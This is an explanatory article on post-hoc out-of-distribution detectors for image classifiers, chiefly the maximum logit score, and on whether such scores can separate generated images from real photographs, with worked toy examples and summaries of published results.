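# The maximum logit score and other post-hoc out-of-distribution detectors, and whether they can tell generated samples from real ones

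## Classifiers, logits and out-of-distribution inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. The task arises mostly with classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, however different the input is from the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but without some extra mechanism it will label the selfie as a dish.

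Post-hoc detectors use an existing classifier's outputs or internal values to compute a single score for how familiar an input looks. One of the simplest, the maximum logit score, is the classifier's largest raw output. Researchers designed these detectors mainly to catch unfamiliar kinds of object, but have since tested whether they can also distinguish generated images from real ones. Those results are much harder to interpret.

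### From pixels to a predicted class

CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, including dogs. Each image is 32 pixels by 32, so to a computer it is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels. A neural network passes that list through many layers of arithmetic. Its last hidden layer holds a new list, usually shorter and often several hundred numbers long, called the features.

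For each class, the network stores one weight per feature and a constant called the bias. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products, and adds the bias. The total is that class's logit, which can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. In the notation of *DCAC* (2026), a paper on detectors, z = Wᵀf + b, where f is the feature vector, W holds the weights, b the biases, and z the logits.

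Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so class k receives exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is always the one with the largest logit.

An invented classifier with three classes, three features and zero biases shows how logits are computed. Its weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) for cat, (1.5, 0.5, 0) for dog and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for truck. If a photograph of a dog has the features (3, 7, 0), its dog logit is 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 + 0 × 0 = 8. The other two rows are for a cactus and a synthetic dog.

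| Input | Features | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 3, 7, 0 | 5, 8, 2 | 0.047, 0.950, 0.002 |
| Photograph of a cactus | 3, 1, 0 | 2, 5, −1 | 0.047, 0.950, 0.002 |
| Generated picture of a dog | 3, 7, 4 | 5, 8, 2 | 0.047, 0.950, 0.002 |

### Why a classifier always gives an answer

*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog, so it has to label a cactus as one or the other. Softmax divides a total probability of one among the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) criticized this and proposed replacing softmax with OpenMax, which includes a separate probability for an unknown class.

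A classifier often does not give a cactus equal probabilities of a third for each class, and the invented classifier shows one reason. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The cactus has a much weaker second feature than the dog, which lowers all three of its logits by 3 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The exponential also magnifies the remaining gaps, so a lead of 3 in the logits becomes a ratio of about 20 to 1 in the probabilities.

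Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured the effect on real networks. A handwritten-digit classifier given random noise had an average top probability of 91%. A ten-class classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of scenes an average top probability of 72%, compared with 10% for a uniform output. However, the top probability tends to be lower for out-of-distribution inputs than for in-distribution ones, so a detector can use it even though its value is misleading.

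A deeper problem is that training rewards a network only for features that help separate its training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', since nothing in training had required the network to tell them apart. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits, not about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A classifier can therefore have low confidence on an ordinary photograph from the training distribution that shows two known objects, and high confidence on an out-of-distribution image. They accept that the detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but claim that better formulas of the same kind cannot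 remove the remaining errors.

The step from features to logits loses more information. In the table, the generated dog differs from the real one only in its third feature, which has a weight of zero for every class, so their logits are identical. In a real network with 512 features and ten classes, the logits depend on at most ten independent directions in feature space, so changes to the features along at least 502 other directions don't affect them. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot common to all detectors that use logits alone.

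### In-distribution, out-of-distribution, and kinds of shift

Most machine learning relies on the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Inputs that satisfy it are in-distribution (ID), and the rest are out-of-distribution (OOD). Definitions of OOD differ on how different the other source has to be. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives a strict definition that requires practically all of the foreign distribution to lie in regions where the reference distribution has practically no mass. A picture of a car is OOD in this sense for a data set of animals. Much everyday usage is looser, and from here on OOD means drawn from a different source than the training data, even if the two sources can sometimes produce near-identical samples.

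A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, while a covariate shift changes how the inputs look but keeps the same classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a system that encounters a bicycle but has no bicycle class, and covariate shift with a system that has to work at night among objects it already covers.

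Whether an input belongs to a new class or is an unusual member of a known one depends on what the classifier has learned. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier for dogs and vehicles that receives a cat. The cat is a new class according to the labels, but the network may have learned only to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is just an unusual-looking member of a class it already has.

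Semantic shifts also differ in distance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of apples or bottles as near-OOD because they also show distinct objects, and handwritten digits or plain textures as far-OOD because they differ in both meaning and low-level statistics. For ImageNet, which usually has 1,000 classes, they found no clear way to separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them and labelled the harder group near-OOD.

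### From a score to a detector

A post-hoc detector is added after training and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. This avoids retraining, which *SABRE* (2026) describes as costly and unstable. The classifier also keeps its accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the detector only adds a score alongside the prediction.

That number is the score, s(x) for an input x. To turn it into a decision, an engineer picks a threshold τ and accepts x as in-distribution if s(x) ≥ τ. For example, she could score 1,000 real images that the classifier did not train on and set τ at the 51st lowest score, so that the detector accepts 950 of them and rejects 50. A higher τ would catch more out-of-distribution inputs but also reject more in-distribution ones, so the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

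This procedure uses no OOD examples. That suits practice, since people who deploy a classifier seldom have examples of the OOD inputs it will meet. *TriScore* (2026), another recent detector, uses only in-distribution data for the same reason. It also means that the threshold fixes only one of the two error rates. The other, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, depends on the OOD inputs themselves.

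### One input, or two sets of samples

A detector of this sort tests whether a single input is unlike the training data. Someone who compares a generative model with reality usually wants to know whether two sets of samples come from the same source. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) frame both problems as statistical hypothesis tests. For a single input, the null hypothesis is that it comes from the training distribution, and a low score counts as evidence against that. For sets, they use a two-sample test, where the null hypothesis is that the reference samples and the test samples have the same underlying distribution. They score every sample in both sets, then compare the two sets of scores as wholes. They write that single-sample detection is suited to finding anomalies but is "not well adapted for detecting distribution shifts".

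The two questions can have different answers. If the engineer runs her detector on 10,000 new images from the source she calibrated it on, it will reject about 500 of them, because she set it to reject one in twenty. Those images are less typical, but the source has not changed. Conversely, suppose that one set of 10,000 ordinary photographs contains 1,000 pictures of dogs and another contains 9,000. No single picture is strange, so a detector would have little basis for rejecting any of them, but the two sources are plainly different.

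The two tasks also have partly separate literatures. *Failing Loudly* (2018) studies shift in a whole data set and uses two-sample tests, while work on OOD detection mostly concerns single inputs. Confusion arises when someone computes a single-input score for a thousand real and a thousand generated images, finds no difference, and concludes that the two sources do not differ.

### The generated dog

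A synthetic picture of a dog is an awkward case for these definitions, because "dog" is one of the classifier's classes but the picture does not come from the same source as the training data. For *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) used three recent image generators (FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512) to produce 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's ten classes, which include dogs, and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. They then tested 17 classifiers trained only on real photographs. The best one labelled 96.86% of the generated test images correctly, compared with 98.83% of the real ones.

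Next they replaced each network's ten-class output with a two-class one, real or synthetic, and trained it further on examples of both. All 17 networks then classified new images from the same sources with more than 97% accuracy, and the best reached 99.94%. Image processing may have made the task easier, since the generated pictures were shrunk with a particular filter and the CIFAR-10 photographs were used as supplied. Whatever the cause, the sources differed in a way that a network could learn, which would have been hard to infer from the loss of only about two points in ten-class accuracy.

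Whether an OOD detector should reject such a picture depends on the definition of OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) defines the aim as finding new classes and counts familiar objects with a changed look as in-distribution, so by its definition the detector should not reject the picture. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a good system should recognise a blurry photograph of a dog as a dog. By that standard, a detector that treats a generated dog like a real one is working correctly. Yang and colleagues, in their survey, place image forensics under a neighbouring task, sensory anomaly detection, where a changed look is enough to make an input anomalous. In *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023), Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues benchmark five kinds of shift and give synthetic images their own category. They point out that a deployed system may need to tell synthetic images from authentic ones whether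 or not it classifies them correctly.

Classifiers are meant to give the same output when only an object's appearance changes, and Li and colleagues observe that this makes the output a poor signal of such changes. But when Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared nine existing detectors, they found that the newer ones reacted more strongly to changes in appearance than to new classes. In one case, a simple zoom on a photograph of an ostrich left the predicted class unchanged but sharply lowered the scores of two detectors. Much of their evidence comes from ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, which differ from ordinary photographs much more than a good synthetic image of a dog does. Whether a given detector will react to the synthetic dog cannot be settled from first principles.

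In what follows, a higher score always means a more familiar input, whereas in *TriScore* and *OpenOOD v1.5* it means a more foreign one. Real samples are treated as in-distribution and generated samples as OOD. The real samples should come from outside the classifier's training set, since a network often gives higher scores to images it was trained on. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, which here is the probability that a random real sample scores higher than a random generated one. The choice of convention does not affect it, because Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC stays the same if one reverses the sign of the scores and also swaps the two roles. Making only one of these changes turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

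## The maximum logit score

The maximum logit score (MLS), which some papers call MaxLogit, is the largest of a classifier's logits. If wₖ is the list of weights for class k, bₖ is its bias and f holds the features of the input x, then

MLS(x) = maxₖ zₖ = maxₖ (wₖ · f + bₖ).

The maximum logit score takes almost no extra computation, because a classifier already has to find its largest logit to predict a class. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), an older baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses the largest class probability instead. New detectors are still compared with both, as in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

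Two inputs with the same MSP can have different MLS values. In the invented classifier for cats, dogs and trucks, the photographs of a dog and a cactus both have an MSP of 0.950, but the dog's MLS is 8 and the cactus's is 5. An MLS threshold of 6 would accept the dog and reject the cactus. The generated dog also has an MLS of 8, so no MLS threshold can separate it from the real one.

The logarithm of MSP shows where the difference comes from:

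log MSP(x) = MLS(x) − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The subtracted term is the energy score, which is also a detector by itself. Both terms are 3 lower for the cactus than for the dog, so the subtraction gives the same result for both images.

### Many similar classes

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed MLS in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) because they found that MSP works poorly for classifiers with hundreds of classes. CIFAR-10's ten classes look fairly different, but many of ImageNet's thousand classes, such as its dog breeds, closely resemble several others. A network may recognise that a photograph shows one of three similar breeds but split the probability among them, so MSP is low even though the picture is ordinary.

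Suppose a classifier has three classes and a familiar photograph gets the logits (10, 9.8, 9.7). Its MSP is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2 + e^−0.3), or about 0.39, close to the lowest possible value of 1/3. An unfamiliar object gets the logits (6, 0, 0), so its MSP is 1 / (1 + 2e^−6), or about 0.995. MSP therefore wrongly ranks the photograph as more likely to be out-of-distribution. MLS is 10 for the photograph and 6 for the object, so it ranks them correctly.

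The example assumes we know which input is familiar, but we can't tell that from the logits alone. An unfamiliar animal that looks a little like all three breeds could also produce three nearly equal logits, and MSP would then be right to flag it. So the argument for MLS depends on the empirical claim that many of the low-confidence inputs to a large classifier are ordinary images from classes that are hard to tell apart.

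Hendrycks and colleagues tested this claim with a second detector, KL matching. For each class, they averaged the network's probabilities over the validation images it assigned to that class, which gave a template of how the network usually spreads its probability for, say, a husky. They scored a new image by how far its probabilities were from the nearest template, so an image with a typical spread counted as familiar even if its top probability was low. KL matching did about as well as MLS, with a mean AUROC on ImageNet of 88.7%, compared with 87.2% for MLS (chance is 50%). They preferred MLS because it needs no validation data.

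### The original experiments

The 2019 paper is a preprint. The conference version, also titled *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2022), has a different main experiment and moves the earlier ImageNet tests to an appendix. "The MaxLogit result" may therefore refer to quite different numbers, depending on the version.

| In-distribution data | OOD data | MSP, AUROC | MLS, AUROC | Version |
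|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Noise, blobs, textures, scenes | 85.2% | 87.2% | Both |
| Places365 (scenes) | Noise, blobs, textures, other scenes | 76.0% | 85.8% | Both |
| CIFAR-10 | Average over several sets | 90.08% | 90.22% | Both |
| PASCAL VOC (several labels per image) | 20 unseen classes | 74.2% | 90.9% | MSP figure in 2022 only |
| MS-COCO (several labels per image) | 20 unseen classes | 70.7% | 90.3% | MSP figure in 2022 only |
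| StreetHazards (simulated driving) | Foreign objects | 87.7% | 89.3% | Both |
| BDD-Anomaly (real driving) | Withheld vehicle types | 87.7% | 92.6% | Both |
| ImageNet-21K-P (about 11,000 classes) | Species | 54.6% | 63.2% | 2022 only |

The first two rows are for a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, trained on either ImageNet or Places365. The researchers compared its scores on ordinary test images with its scores on images from other sources, which they had not used for training or tuning. MLS gained only 0.14 points on CIFAR-10, which fits their explanation, because a classifier with ten distinct classes should rarely split its probability between them.

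The averages in the first two rows are less reliable than they look. About half of MLS's ten-point lead on Places365 comes from a single test set of computer-generated blobs, where MLS scored 98% and MSP 72%. On Places69, which contains photographs of scene types missing from Places365, MLS led by only three points, 64% to 61%. Of the five test sets, Places69 is the closest to the practical problem of recognising a new class, and neither detector did well on it. The ImageNet results also contain an error, since the six MSP entries average 83.8%, not the stated 85.2%. MLS led by about two points if the stated average is right, or about three and a half if the entries are.

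The evidence for MLS is much stronger on images with several labels. A classifier for such images gives each class a separate probability, because a photograph can show both a dog and a bicycle. If the dog and bicycle logits are both 6 and a third logit is 0, softmax gives the first two about 0.5 each, so the MSP score is low even though the picture is clear. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the detectors on 20 classes absent from the training sets, including dolphins, sunflowers and croissants. MLS beat MSP by 16.7 points on PASCAL VOC and 19.6 on MS-COCO.

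In the driving tests, the network labels every pixel of a street scene, and the detector scores each pixel separately. StreetHazards contains simulated streets with 250 different foreign objects inserted. BDD-Anomaly contains real driving photographs and treats motorcycles, trains and bicycles as anomalies, so every image with one of these vehicles was removed from the training data. At the threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous pixels in BDD-Anomaly, MSP falsely flagged 24.5% of the ordinary pixels, compared with 14.0% for MLS.

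Many false alarms from both detectors were along the outlines of ordinary objects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest why MLS had fewer. Where a road meets a car, the road logit falls as the car logit rises, so the network's confidence dips at the border, but the larger of the two logits can stay about the same.

The 2022 version added a test set called Species, because the usual OOD sets had become unreliable for networks trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 22,000 classes. For instance, more than 1,000 of those classes overlap with CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 images are familiar to such a network. Species has over 700,000 photographs from the wildlife website iNaturalist, covering more than a thousand species that are not in ImageNet-21K.

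Across three networks of different designs, MLS's average AUROC on Species ranged from 61.9% to 63.2%, and MSP's from 53.7% to 54.7%. MLS was clearly better, but a detector with an AUROC of 63% still gives many unknown species higher scores than known classes. For unknown mammals, MLS did no better than chance on any of the three networks, and MSP was slightly ahead of it on two, although the paper says MLS did better on every test set.

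### Direction and length

The product wₖ · f depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle θₖ between them:

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖f‖ cos θₖ + bₖ.

Here ‖f‖ is the length, or norm, of the feature vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the feature vector points in the same direction as the class's weight vector and 0 if the two are at right angles. A logit can therefore be large because the feature vector aligns well with the class's weights, because it is long, or both.

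In the invented classifier, the dog weights have a length of 1.58 and the bias is zero, so the dog logit is 1.58 times the product of the two middle columns, apart from rounding.

| Input | Length of features | Cosine with dog weights | Dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 7.62 | 0.66 | 8 |
| Photograph of a cactus | 3.16 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Generated picture of a dog | 8.60 | 0.59 | 8 |

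The cactus's feature vector points exactly in the dog direction, so only its short length distinguishes it from a dog. The generated dog has a longer feature vector than the real dog but a smaller cosine with the dog direction. Length or cosine alone would separate the two dogs, but the logit multiplies them, and the differences cancel.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argue in *Open-Set Recognition* that, in real networks, the length of the feature vector is what lets the maximum logit separate known classes from unseen ones. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying images from known classes while rejecting images from unseen ones. Earlier researchers had noticed that images from unseen classes tend to have shorter feature vectors, and Vaze and colleagues traced this to the loss, which training tries to reduce. For an example whose correct class is c, the loss is −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

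Suppose the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the biases are zero, so that doubling the feature vector doubles every logit. Doubling lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the first class is correct, but raises it from 1.41 to 2.14 if the second class is correct. Training thus tends to lengthen the features of easy examples and shorten those of examples the network often gets wrong. Vaze and colleagues expect a trained network to give unseen classes short features too, as it does hard examples.

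They checked this with a small network trained on six of CIFAR-10's classes. At the start of training, images from the six known classes and the four withheld ones had feature vectors of similar length, but the vectors for the known classes grew much more as training went on. Feature length alone was a good score for recognising the withheld classes.

Softmax ignores only changes that add the same amount to every logit. A longer feature vector also widens the gaps between logits, which does affect softmax, so MSP keeps some of the useful information about length that Vaze and colleagues conclude softmax discards. This may be why the choice of score mattered less than their headline result suggests. Their MLS baseline beat previously published MSP figures by an average of 15.6 AUROC points across six benchmarks, but most of the gain came from longer and better training. MSP with similarly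 improved training was only about 1.7 points behind MLS on average. When they scored the same basic network both ways on TinyImageNet, MSP got 68.9% and MLS got 69.6%.

Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached nearly the opposite view of feature length. They ignored the biases and treated the class weights as equally long, which is roughly true late in training. MLS then amounts to the product of two scores that they could test separately. MaxCosine is the largest cosine between the features and any class's weights, and MaxNorm is the length of the features. They trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in three ways and measured the average AUROC against six other image sets.

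| Training | MSP | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | MLS | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 76.21% | 81.78% | 56.93% | 80.96% | 82.34% |
| Focal loss (more weight on hard examples) | 82.06% | 81.52% | 43.85% | 80.18% | 83.14% |
| Center loss (pulls each class's features together) | 74.92% | 78.96% | 64.88% | 78.98% | 80.34% |

Length was a poor detector in all three cases. With focal loss it did worse than chance, so the OOD images usually had longer features than the CIFAR-100 images. Zhang and Xiang conclude that most of MLS's detection performance comes from the cosine and that including length reduces it.

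In Zhang and Xiang's own table, though, MLS was only 0.8 points behind MaxCosine with the standard loss, 1.3 behind with focal loss and level with it for center loss. Their weighted sum of cosine and length beat MaxCosine every time, so length carries some information. The problem with MLS seems to be that multiplying the two fixes their relative influence, whereas a weighted sum lets the researcher choose it. Zhang and Xiang chose the weight by testing on random noise.

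Although the two papers reach different conclusions, Zhang and Xiang also found that OOD images had shorter features on average than CIFAR-100 test images, as Vaze and colleagues would predict. But the two groups overlapped heavily. MaxNorm's AUROC of 56.93% means that a random CIFAR-100 test image had longer features than a random OOD image only 57% of the time. Vaze and colleagues withheld classes from the same data set, while Zhang and Xiang used images from other data sets, which differ in style and resolution as well as content. Feature length may be a better sign of a new class than of a new source, but neither paper tested that directly.

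The value of length also depends on training. When Zhang and Xiang replaced the final layer with one that uses only cosines and added center loss, MaxNorm rose to 89.85% and beat MaxCosine, which had 77.40%. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of training a network with five post-hoc scores and found a case where training makes length less useful. For networks trained only on known classes, scores that use length, including MLS, generally did better than those that don't.

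Methods that train on examples of unknown classes and push their features towards zero also shrank the features of a known class when the examples closely resembled it. In a test on handwritten characters, some networks were trained with unknown symbols that looked like a 1 or a 9. At the operating threshold, these networks accepted and correctly labelled between 58.1% and 88.7% of 1s, compared with over 96.7% of digits other than 1 and 9. A score based on feature length then rejects familiar inputs, and no post-hoc detector can restore information that the features have lost.

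### Classifier accuracy and new classes

Vaze and colleagues are better known for finding that classifiers that are more accurate on their known classes are also better at detecting unseen ones. One might expect the reverse, because a network that specialises in its training classes could have learned features that respond to nothing else.

They first trained a small network on the standard open-set benchmarks, withholding some classes each time. They used MSP and two versions of a specialised training method called ARPL, but not MLS. Across data sets and methods, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

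They then tested ImageNet-trained networks of several designs on two sets of 1,000 unseen classes from the larger ImageNet-21K-P collection. ImageNet's classes form a tree (an elephant is a mammal, which is a vertebrate, and so on), so they could measure how far each new class was from the known ones. They put distant classes in an "easy" set and close ones in a "hard" set. The correlation was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy one. Among the ResNets alone, it was about 0.99 on the hard set and 1.00 on the easy one.

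Their explanation is that better classifiers are better calibrated. When a well-calibrated network gives its answer a probability of 70%, the answer is right about 70% of the time. Such a network should be less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and it is always wrong about an image from an unseen class. This argument is informal, because calibration on images from the training distribution doesn't guarantee calibration on other images.

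Detection can also improve a great deal with little change in accuracy. Zhang and Xiang changed the loss and the final layer of their ImageNet networks and combined a cosine score from one network with a length score from another. The average AUROC was 93.16%, compared with 86.60% for MLS on an ordinary network, while accuracy rose only from 72.18% to 72.54%. This is not a post-hoc result, since they retrained the networks.

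The correlation is about new classes, so it gives no reason to expect that improving a classifier will help MLS separate generated images of dogs from real ones. A more accurate classifier should, if anything, classify a generated dog as a dog with higher confidence.

### Inputs that the score must accept

MLS accepts any input with at least one logit above the threshold. In the invented classifier, an input with the features (0, 16, 0) has the logits (8, 8, 8). Cat, dog and truck are equally probable, so the input's MSP is one third, the lowest possible. Its MLS is still 8, the same as that of the photograph of a dog.

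The other logits often help identify OOD images in ways the maximum alone cannot. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares the sorted logits of familiar and OOD images and finds that familiar ones tend to have a higher peak, while OOD ones have higher logits for the classes the network did not pick. By that measure, an image with logits (8, 7, 7) looks more like an OOD image than one with (8, 0, 0), but MLS gives both the same score. This is in tension with the original argument for MLS, which associated nearly equal logits with ordinary photographs from groups of many similar classes. Both patterns occur, and which is more common probably depends on the classes and the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) chooses for each network how many of the top logits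 to use alongside the maximum. On ImageNet this cut FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, by 6.73% compared with MLS.

Using more logits doesn't help if the input differs from the training data only in ways that don't affect any logit. *COSTARR* (2025) explains the failures of earlier detectors with the "familiarity hypothesis", which holds that logit-based scores reject an unknown input only when it lacks familiar features, not because it has new ones. A horse with wings still has all the features of a horse, so the wings may go undetected. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) makes the same point about anomaly detection in general, where detectors that rely on familiar features consistently miss anomalies that consist of new ones. *COSTARR* adds that unknown inputs whose feature vectors have very large norms can get large logits even if the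 weights for the relevant features are small.

An input can score highly without resembling any object. Vaze and colleagues tested two classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and found that MLS was worse at detecting random noise than at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs, although a person would find the noise far easier to reject. The AUROCs were 73.5% for noise and 77.7% for photographs with one classifier, and 78.9% and 83.2% with the other.

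The theoretical case for MLS depends on assumptions about OOD inputs. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Lei, Ji and Liu, 2025) interprets MLS as a measure of how much of a known class an input contains. In its mathematical model, each class has two typical features, such as the eyes and ears of a cat. A member of the class contains at least one of them at a strength of 1 or more. An OOD input contains such features only at strengths of at most 0.4, like a car whose headlights slightly resemble a cat's eyes. The two features of a class can then add up to at most 0.8 in an OOD input, so a network that responds equally to every feature will give it a lower MLS than any member of a known class.

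Lei and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't behave as neatly as their model, and they found OOD inputs with unexpectedly high maximum logits. The model's assumption about OOD inputs is a more serious problem for generated images. A good synthetic car has wheels and headlights at full strength, so the model's guarantee doesn't apply to it, and the same reasoning predicts that it will score high.

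## Other post-hoc detectors

Post-hoc detectors differ mainly in what they take from the network. Some use only the logits or probabilities, some use the feature vector, some combine the two, and some change the features before the network computes its logits. A detector cannot find a difference between two inputs if that difference has already disappeared at the stage it uses.

### Scores from the logits

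MSP, MLS and the energy score, log Σₖ exp(zₖ), all start from the same K logits. Many papers put a minus sign in front of the energy score, so that a higher energy means a less familiar input. The sum contains exp(MLS), and none of its K terms is larger, so it lies between exp(MLS) and K × exp(MLS). Taking logarithms gives

MLS ≤ energy ≤ MLS + log K.

The energy score is close to MLS when one logit is far above the rest, and reaches MLS + log K when all K logits are equal. The gap is at most 1.1 with three classes, 2.3 with ten and 6.9 with a thousand.

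This gap, r, equals −log MSP, because log MSP = MLS − energy, so it measures how widely the network spreads its probability. MSP depends only on r and falls as r grows. MLS does not include r, while the energy score is MLS + r. For a given MLS, a wider spread therefore raises the energy score and lowers MSP. The table gives the scores for the invented classifier's three images and for the input with features (0, 16, 0), whose logits are all 8.

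| Input | MLS | MSP | Energy | GEN | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 8 | 0.950 | 8.05 | −2.02 | 4.5 |
| Photograph of a cactus | 5 | 0.950 | 5.05 | −2.02 | 4.5 |
| Generated picture of a dog | 8 | 0.950 | 8.05 | −2.02 | 4.5 |
| Input with equal logits | 8 | 0.333 | 9.10 | −2.58 | 0 |

The energy score ranks the input with equal logits above the photograph of the dog, although that input's three classes are equally probable. This is the energy score's typical failure, and it matters more as the number of classes grows. With ten classes, MLS and energy perform almost equally well. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports AUROCs of 89.90% for MLS and 90.00% for energy on a CIFAR-10 network.

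On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the ranking of the three scores depends on the network. Shijo and colleagues measured FPR95, where lower is better, on six OOD image sets.

| Network | MSP | MLS | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.82% | 80.26% | 86.06% |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.95% | 66.39% | 64.33% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.19% | 47.94% | 48.67% |

So a large r suggests an OOD image for ResNet-50d but, if anything, an in-distribution one for MobileNetV3. We can't tell from the formulas which will hold for a new network.

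*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for the energy score. Suppose the logits define a joint probability density over inputs and classes, p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z, where Z is a constant that makes the total equal one. Summing over the classes gives log p(x) = energy(x) − log Z. Nobody can compute Z in practice, but it is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy would rank them by probability density.

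The weak point of the energy score is the assumption that it tracks the density of real images. Adding the same constant to every logit raises the score by that constant but leaves the softmax probabilities and the usual training loss unchanged, so training a classifier gives no direct reason for the assumption to hold.

#### ODIN

ODIN computes MSP after two changes, one to the logits and one to the image. It divides every logit by a temperature T, and it shifts each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability:

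x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxₖ pₖ(x)).

The detector runs the image through the network, backpropagates to find which direction to shift each pixel, and runs the altered image through again. Its designers wanted to widen the gap in MSP between familiar and OOD images.

Changing the temperature alone can reverse a ranking. At T = 1, the logits (6, 4, 4) have an MSP of 0.787, higher than the 0.731 for (6, 5, −4). At T = 10, the first falls to 0.379 and the second to 0.440, so the second now ranks higher. Ordinary softmax gives almost no weight to the −4, whereas a high temperature makes all the logits count. As T grows, the ranking approaches that of the largest logit minus the average logit. This fits the explanation in Wu and colleagues' review that ODIN works mostly because the temperature moves the softmax score back towards the logits.

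Both T and ε need tuning, and Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) point out in *GEN* that choosing T requires OOD samples. ODIN can also do worse than MSP, the score it modifies. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for near-OOD images was 82.87%, compared with 88.03% for MSP.

#### GEN

Liu and colleagues' own detector, GEN, uses only the probabilities, so it works even with a commercial classifier that hides its logits and features. It sorts the probabilities, keeps the M largest and computes

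GEN(x) = −Σₘ pₘ^γ (1 − pₘ)^γ.

The sum is a form of entropy, which is small when one class has nearly all the probability. An exponent γ well below 1 makes it very sensitive to small probabilities. In the invented classifier's output for the photograph of a dog, the cat class has twenty times the probability of the truck class (0.047 against 0.002), but with γ = 0.1 they contribute 0.73 and 0.55 to the sum. With a thousand classes, random variation in hundreds of tiny probabilities could dominate the score, so GEN uses only the M largest probabilities. Liu and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 and M = 100 for ImageNet.

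Averaged over four ImageNet networks, GEN had an AUROC of 85.75%, compared with 81.19% for MSP, 81.07% for MLS and 78.81% for energy. MLS and energy both did better than GEN on one of the four, a Vision Transformer.

#### LogitGap and ATLI

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* is also the source of LogitGap, which turns the paper's observation about flatter OOD logits into a score. If z′₁ is the largest logit, z′₂ the next largest and so on, LogitGap is the average lead of the largest over the next N − 1:

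LogitGap(x) = (1 / (N − 1)) Σⱼ (z′₁ − z′ⱼ), for j from 2 to N.

When N covers every class, LogitGap ranks inputs exactly as a softmax score does at a very high temperature. The paper proves that LogitGap makes no more false acceptances than the softmax score if the softmax temperature is above 2(K − 1). For ImageNet this threshold is 1,998, so the proof does not cover ordinary MSP, which uses a temperature of 1.

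N should be large enough to include the informative logits but small enough to leave out the tail, where familiar and OOD images overlap. Values between 20% and 50% of the number of classes worked consistently. On the CIFAR-10 network, LogitGap's average FPR95 was 34.91%, compared with 37.17% for MSP and 48.23% for MLS. But like MSP, LogitGap depends only on differences between logits, so it cannot separate the dog from the cactus, whereas MLS can.

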